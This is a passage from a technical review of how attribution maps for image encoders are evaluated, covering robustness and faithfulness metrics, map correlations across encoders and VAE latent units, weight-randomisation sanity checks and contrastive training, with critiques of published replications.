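The order of methods should stay constant across models if OSR measures the method and not the model, but the scale of the scores could also explain a constant order. The definition compares raw maps without rescaling them, so dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make it look ten times as robust. Methods whose scores are naturally small might then come first for any model. The threshold for deciding that a model treats two inputs as similar is also loose. The examples use δ = 5, and if the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted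 class's logit cuts the odds of that class by a factor of about 148.

A more robust method can also be less faithful. Integrated gradients had low robustness but high fidelity, which measures how well attributions predict the effect of removing features. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off. There must be one at the extreme, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly robust but explain nothing.

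For an encoder, the natural version replaces the logit with the whole representation and requires ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ ≤ δ. One could set δ to a small fraction of the typical distance between the representations of two different images, and compare pixel rankings instead of raw scores. A contrastive encoder might not need a generative network, because its training already makes the representations of recoloured copies of a picture similar. One would keep the copies whose representations stay within δ of the original's and check whether their maps agree.

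Even then, a faithful method could fail. If an encoder outputs max(x₁, x₂), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same representation, but it depends on x₁ for the first input and on x₂ for the second. Limiting how far apart the inputs may be, as ρ is supposed to do, makes such cases rarer.

### Do faithfulness metrics agree?

Recent comparisons, all for models with ordinary outputs, suggest that different metrics agree only in part on which attribution methods are best, which makes the weaknesses of any one metric matter more. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, ranked attribution methods with several faithfulness metrics and measured how well the rankings correlated. A group of metrics that includes the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) and sufficiency agreed strongly. Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the scores of a set of features match the effect of removing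 them, correlated moderately with the others, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity showed no correlation with the rest.

The strong agreement may partly reflect shared errors, because AOPC and sufficiency both remove features and record the change in the output. Unfamiliar images or a badly chosen baseline can therefore distort both metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which a method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another, and it recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

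Some of the disagreement arises without any error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when one removes the top features, so it is the closest to the masking test. Sufficiency keeps only those features, as insertion does. Infidelity changes the input by small or large amounts, uses the scores to predict the change in the output, and squares the prediction error.

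The three-feature encoder from earlier shows how this can reverse a result. At the input (3, 1, 0.5), saliency gives the scores (0, 1, 2) and integrated gradients gives (4, 1, 1). Lowering every feature by 0.1 lowers g_x from 6 to 5.7. Saliency correctly predicts this fall of 0.1 × (0 + 1 + 2) = 0.3, while integrated gradients predicts 0.1 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.6, twice the true value. Infidelity with small changes therefore ranks saliency higher. Integrated gradients did better in the masking test on the same encoder, and it is right about the effect of removing x₁ altogether.

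Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" leaves such choices open, and that the purpose of the explanation has to justify them. To learn why an image search returned a particular picture, a user would do best to remove parts of the query, rerun the search's own similarity measure and check whether the picture still comes up. For someone worried that slight noise in a heartbeat recording could change its representation, small changes to the input are the better test, even if the ranking they favour does worse than random masking.

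## Comparing attribution maps across encoders and latent units

The masking test evaluates an attribution map by changing the input. Another evaluation compares maps with each other, without changing the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar used it to test whether encoders trained on different pretext tasks depend on different pixels, and whether different latent units of the same encoder do.

They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if one map's scores rise linearly with the other's, −1 if they fall linearly and 0 if there is no linear relation. Multiplying every score in a map by ten doesn't change the correlation, so maps from encoders of different scale can be compared. However, their formula pools the pixels of all test images into one calculation. An image whose representation vector is three times as long as another's tends to have scores about nine times as large,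 so a few such images could dominate the result.

The correlation between two encoders' attribution maps doesn't show on its own whether the encoders depend on the same pixels. It can be high because the attribution method largely ignores the encoder and follows the image, or low because the maps are noisy.

### Encoders with different pretext tasks

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four MNIST encoders that had the same layers and represented each image as four numbers. Three came from autoencoders trained to reconstruct, denoise or inpaint digits, and the fourth was the inner part of a digit classifier. They computed the attribution maps using label-free Gradient SHAP with a black baseline. The table shows the average correlations between the maps over five runs, along with those from two replications, one of which also tried integrated gradients.

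| Pair of encoders | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Pariza and colleagues | Langezaal and colleagues | Langezaal and colleagues, integrated gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reconstruction, denoising | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Reconstruction, inpainting | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Denoising, inpainting | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Reconstruction, classifier | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
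| Denoising, classifier | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Inpainting, classifier | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The Gradient SHAP figures replicate very well, and Papp and colleagues also report moderate correlations between tasks. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that encoders with different pretext tasks are not interchangeable. They cite a 2003 eye-tracking study in which the correlation between where two people look was typically in the same range, and suggest that two encoders differ about as much as two people do.

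On MNIST, though, two maps can reach this level without agreeing about any part of the digit. With a black baseline and no added noise, Gradient SHAP gives every black pixel a score of zero for every encoder, and about 81% of pixels are black. Suppose that on the remaining 19% both encoders' scores have the same average μ and standard deviation σ but are otherwise unrelated. The correlation over all pixels is then

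r = 0.81μ² / (σ² + 0.81μ²).

This gives 0.45 if σ equals μ and 0.31 if σ is 1.35 times μ, which covers the whole published range. Completeness makes the average score positive whenever the digit's representation is longer than the black image's, so it is reasonable to assume μ is positive. The studies don't report σ and μ, but computing the correlation over the ink alone would show how much agreement remains.

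If the shared background does inflate the figures, the encoders agree even less than the table shows, which supports the claim that they are not interchangeable. But the pretext task may not be the reason for the low agreement. None of the three studies reports the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task from different starting weights. If two denoising encoders also correlated at about 0.4, changing the task would make no more difference than retraining.

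*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) does not score attribution methods on agreement between models. It cites research on the "Rashomon effect", the finding that models trained on the same data very often learn different features.

### Does more agreement mean a better method?

Langezaal and colleagues added a stacked capsule autoencoder, bringing the total to ten pairs. The average correlation across these pairs was 0.406 for integrated gradients and 0.379 for Gradient SHAP. They suggested that integrated gradients is the better method, since it also took less computing time.

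The correlations don't support this. A method that returned the image itself as its map would get a correlation of 1 on every pair without running any encoder. A faithful method would score low if two encoders depended on opposite halves of a digit.

Higher agreement could be a good sign if it reflected less random error. Gradient SHAP uses random samples, and random errors lower a correlation. If this were the only difference between the two methods, errors making up 7% of the variance of each Gradient SHAP map would explain the gap, since 0.93 × 0.406 is about 0.38. But such errors should lower all ten correlations by a similar proportion, and integrated gradients was higher on only five pairs, lower on four and level on one. Its whole lead comes from the three pairs among the reconstruction, denoising and inpainting encoders. On the other seven, Gradient SHAP was slightly ahead on average.

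Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the classifier's maps were as close to the autoencoders' maps as those were to each other, and concluded that classification is not a special task in this respect. With Gradient SHAP, their autoencoders' maps had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other and 0.39 with the classifier's maps. With integrated gradients, the averages in the replication were 0.45 and 0.38, so the autoencoders' maps were closer to each other than to the classifier's. The standard deviations for the three pairs were 0.05 to 0.07, so this reversal needs repeating, but the answer may depend on the attribution method.

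The capsule autoencoder's maps agree about as well with the classifier's as with the inpainting encoder's. With Gradient SHAP the correlation was 0.43 for the classifier and 0.41 for the inpainting encoder, and with integrated gradients both were 0.42. Langezaal and colleagues report that agreement is best with the inpainting encoder, and suggest that this is because it and the capsule autoencoder must both cope with hidden parts of an image, but their own figures give little reason to look for an explanation.

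### Randomising the weights

An untrained encoder would have been a useful addition to these comparisons. If its maps also correlated with the others at about 0.4, the agreement would have little to do with what the encoders had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a check of this kind for classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomized can't be explaining what the network learned. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels, a test with no direct equivalent for an encoder trained without labels. Arrighi and colleagues cite the paper as observing that pixel-level methods are highly sensitive to edges and fine texture, which is partly why they chose GradCAM.

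Passing the check is weak evidence, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass perfectly. Failing it is also hard to interpret. On MNIST with a black baseline, the maps of a trained and a random encoder share all their zeros, so they can correlate at 0.4. A random convolutional layer also responds to edges, so a random encoder may depend on the strokes of a digit, and if it does, a faithful map should show them.

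The auxiliary function creates a further difficulty for encoders. Suppose the last layer multiplies a vector h(x) from the layer below by a matrix W, and we replace W with independent random weights. The new auxiliary function is

⟨W h(x), W h(x̃)⟩ ≈ constant × ⟨h(x), h(x̃)⟩,

because random projections roughly preserve inner products. With normally distributed weights, the typical relative error in the squared length of the representation is √(2/k), where k is the number of coordinates. That is 71% for the four coordinates of the MNIST encoder, but only 6% for 512. In a large encoder, the new map therefore explains the trained layers below, and it may look much like the original for a good reason. Randomising only the last layer disrupts a classifier more, because it scrambles the evidence for each class.

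A version of the check for encoders would have to randomise all the layers, leave out pixels that equal the baseline, and use several random networks. The weight randomisation in the REPEAT study doesn't provide this check, because it tested the uncertainty maps, not the importance scores.

### Separate maps for separate latent units

Maps can also differ within one encoder, where each coordinate, or latent unit, can have its own. Separate maps should be most useful for disentangled VAEs. In one common kind, the β-VAE, training minimises

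reconstruction error + β · KL(q(h|x) ‖ p(h)).

The second term is the penalty that keeps the encoder's distribution, q(h|x), close to a standard normal distribution, p(h). With β = 1, this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β penalizes information stored in the representation more heavily, which is supposed to disentangle the units. The TC-VAE puts the extra weight only on the part of the penalty that measures dependence between units.

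If one unit follows a shape's size and another its position, one might expect their maps to highlight different pixels, and to differ more as β rises. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this using VAEs with three latent units on MNIST and six on dSprites, a set of generated images of simple shapes. For each dataset, they report training 120 VAEs, 20 of each type at each of β = 1, 5 and 10. They computed a Gradient SHAP map for every unit and averaged the correlations between maps over all pairs of units.

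They then compared these averages with β using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. It was −0.15 on MNIST and 0.43 on dSprites. A correlation of −0.15 from 120 models is hard to distinguish from no relation, while 0.43 means that the maps became more alike as β rose. Langezaal and colleagues found that the code Crabbé and van der Schaar released trains only five VAEs of each kind. If the published correlations came from that code, they are less certain.

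Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the result by noting that different causes can affect the same pixels. An encoder can read a shape's position and size from the same edges. Disentangled units would then have overlapping maps even if the encoder and the attribution method both worked correctly.

The replications agree that raising β doesn't reliably separate the maps, but not on much else. Langezaal and colleagues found these average correlations over five runs:

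| Dataset | Type of VAE | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | β-VAE | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| MNIST | TC-VAE | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.304 | 0.238 | 0.370 |
| dSprites | TC-VAE | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.403 |

In the replication by Langezaal and colleagues, the lowest correlations came from a TC-VAE with β = 10 on MNIST and a β-VAE with β = 5 on dSprites. In the original study, they came from a β-VAE with β = 10 and a TC-VAE with β = 1, and Pariza and colleagues name the same two. When Langezaal and colleagues asked about the differences, the original team replied that VAEs are extremely unstable and difficult to seed. Langezaal and colleagues also warn that drawing firm conclusions from their plots might be "unproductive".

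#### The sign of a latent unit

Another problem is that the published formula correlates *signed* scores, although the sign of a latent unit is arbitrary. Suppose the maps of three units all correlate with each other at 0.6. If training had given the first unit the opposite sign, and the decoder had reversed it again, the VAE's reconstructions and penalty would be the same. But two of the three correlations would be −0.6, and the average would fall from 0.6 to −0.2. This kind of cancellation may partly explain the tiny MNIST averages in the table.

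Signed scores can also be uncorrelated when two units depend on exactly the same pixels. For example, one unit might encode the centre of a horizontal white bar and another its width. Brightening the pixel just beyond either end of the bar moves the centre half a pixel towards that end and adds one pixel to the width. For the left and right pixels, the centre unit therefore has the scores (−½, ½) and the width unit has (1, 1). If all other scores are zero, the correlation between the two units' maps is 0 with signed scores and 1 with absolute scores.

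Crabbé and van der Schaar's other measure does use absolute scores. For each pixel, they calculate unit j's share p_j of the total absolute score, and then the entropy of these shares, −Σ_j p_j ln p_j. The entropy is zero if only one unit depends on the pixel and highest if all units depend on it equally (ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for three units). The average entropy fell as β rose, with Spearman correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites.

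This could reflect specialisation or units becoming inactive. If three units share every pixel equally and one becomes inactive, the entropy drops from 1.10 to 0.69, even though the two remaining units have identical maps. A large β encourages this, because an inactive unit incurs no penalty. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that one of the six dSprites units they plotted seemed inactive, and that the entropies stayed fairly close to the maximum in any case.

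#### Training for smoother maps

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested that training could include a preference about the maps themselves, known as an attribution prior. Pariza and colleagues tried this on MNIST. They added λΩ to the training loss, where

Ω = Σ |φ_{i+1,j} − φ_{i,j}| + |φ_{i,j+1} − φ_{i,j}|.

φ_{i,j} is the score of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pixels and training images. The penalty is small when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. With it, the correlation between units fell clearly as β rose, for all four values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1. In one TC-VAE, a unit focused on the lower right of a 6 and another on the top and left. Pariza and colleagues conclude that the maps of such VAEs are no longer hard to interpret, and that the original claim doesn't hold for every disentangled VAE.

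The finding limits the original claim, but it concerns a different encoder. The penalty changes what the encoder learns, so the tidier maps don't help explain a VAE trained without it. It also isn't obvious why the penalty should make the units' maps differ, since two maps can be both smooth and identical. Pariza and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

An encoder can also reduce Ω just by responding less to its input, because halving every score halves the penalty. The masking results for these VAEs partly fit this. In five of the six combinations of VAE type and β, blackening the whole digit moved the representation less at λ = 0.1 than without the penalty.

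The published losses can't show whether the penalty made the VAEs worse at reconstruction. The table lists the same reconstruction loss for the β-VAE and the TC-VAE in all 12 combinations of β and λ. Two models with different training objectives are unlikely to match every time, so some of these numbers were probably copied by mistake.

What a unit represents can be tested more directly on dSprites, because the factors that generate each image are known. One can change only the size of a shape and record which units respond. An attribution map could then show which pixels each of these units relies on to respond to size.

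### Contrastive training with labels

The training objective can affect attribution maps even when the task stays the same. Arrighi and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with cross-entropy to networks trained with two contrastive objectives that use labels. Supervised contrastive loss pulls together the representations of all images in a class and pushes other classes away. Triplet loss takes three images at a time and requires the first to be closer, by a set margin, to an image from its own class than to one from another class.

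They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, which has 50 classes and outlines of the objects, using five random seeds for each objective. Since the contrastive networks have no class scores, the researchers trained a linear probe on their 512-number representations. GradCAM then explained the predicted class. They also used Eigen-CAM, which takes the main pattern of activity (the first principal component) in the last convolutional layer and needs neither a class nor gradients. These are the GradCAM results:

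| Dataset and measure | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.3% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-flipping (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, stability under noise (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-S50, accuracy | 89.2% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-S50, pixel-flipping (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
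| ImageNet-S50, stability under noise (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet-S50, similarity of maps for two classes (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The pixel-flipping score is the area under the curve of the prediction as the top-ranked pixels are removed. The printed formula uses the drop in the prediction, for which higher would be better, but the description and the stated direction (lower is better) fit the prediction itself. Stability is the structural similarity between an image's attribution maps before and after slight noise is added to the image.

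Supervised contrastive training gave the best pixel-flipping scores and the most compact maps on both datasets. But on ImageNet-S50 its maps for two different classes were more alike, which makes them less useful for explaining why the network chose one class over another. Triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10 and poorly on ImageNet-S50.

Lower pixel-flipping scores don't necessarily mean more faithful maps here, because the networks differ as well as the maps. If a network loses confidence as soon as any pixels are removed, every ranking gets a low score, even a random one, and the study reports no random control. Eigen-CAM takes no account of the predicted class, yet on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.36, 0.26 and 0.32 for the three objectives, almost the same as GradCAM. This suggests that differences between the networks affect the scores. Arrighi and colleagues say that the cross-entropy maps may not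 be less faithful, and that contrastive networks may instead give more reliable predictions on altered images.

The supervised contrastive networks differed in more than their training objective. They were trained on more strongly altered images, including colour changes and, on ImageNet-S50, blurring. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 200. Either difference could change how a network reacts to missing pixels or noise.

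The researchers consider their comparison with the object outlines inconclusive because the standard deviations are large. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 84% of images for cross-entropy, 85% for supervised contrastive loss and 67% for triplet loss, with standard deviations of 0.37, 0.36 and 0.47. Scoring each image 0 or 1 would produce standard deviations of this size, so they seem to describe variation between images, not between training runs. With 500 test images, the averages would be accurate to about two percentage points, ignoring differences between runs, and triplet loss's lower score would look real, although it would still measure agreement with human outlines rather than faithfulness.

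The study is mainly a reason to run a similar comparison on encoders trained without labels. It used labels to choose which images the contrastive networks pulled together, to train the linear probe and to define the class that GradCAM explained. Arrighi and colleagues plan to look for ways to explain the representations without the probe. One option would be to give GradCAM the auxiliary function instead of a class score, and to compare each network's masking curve with that network's random control.
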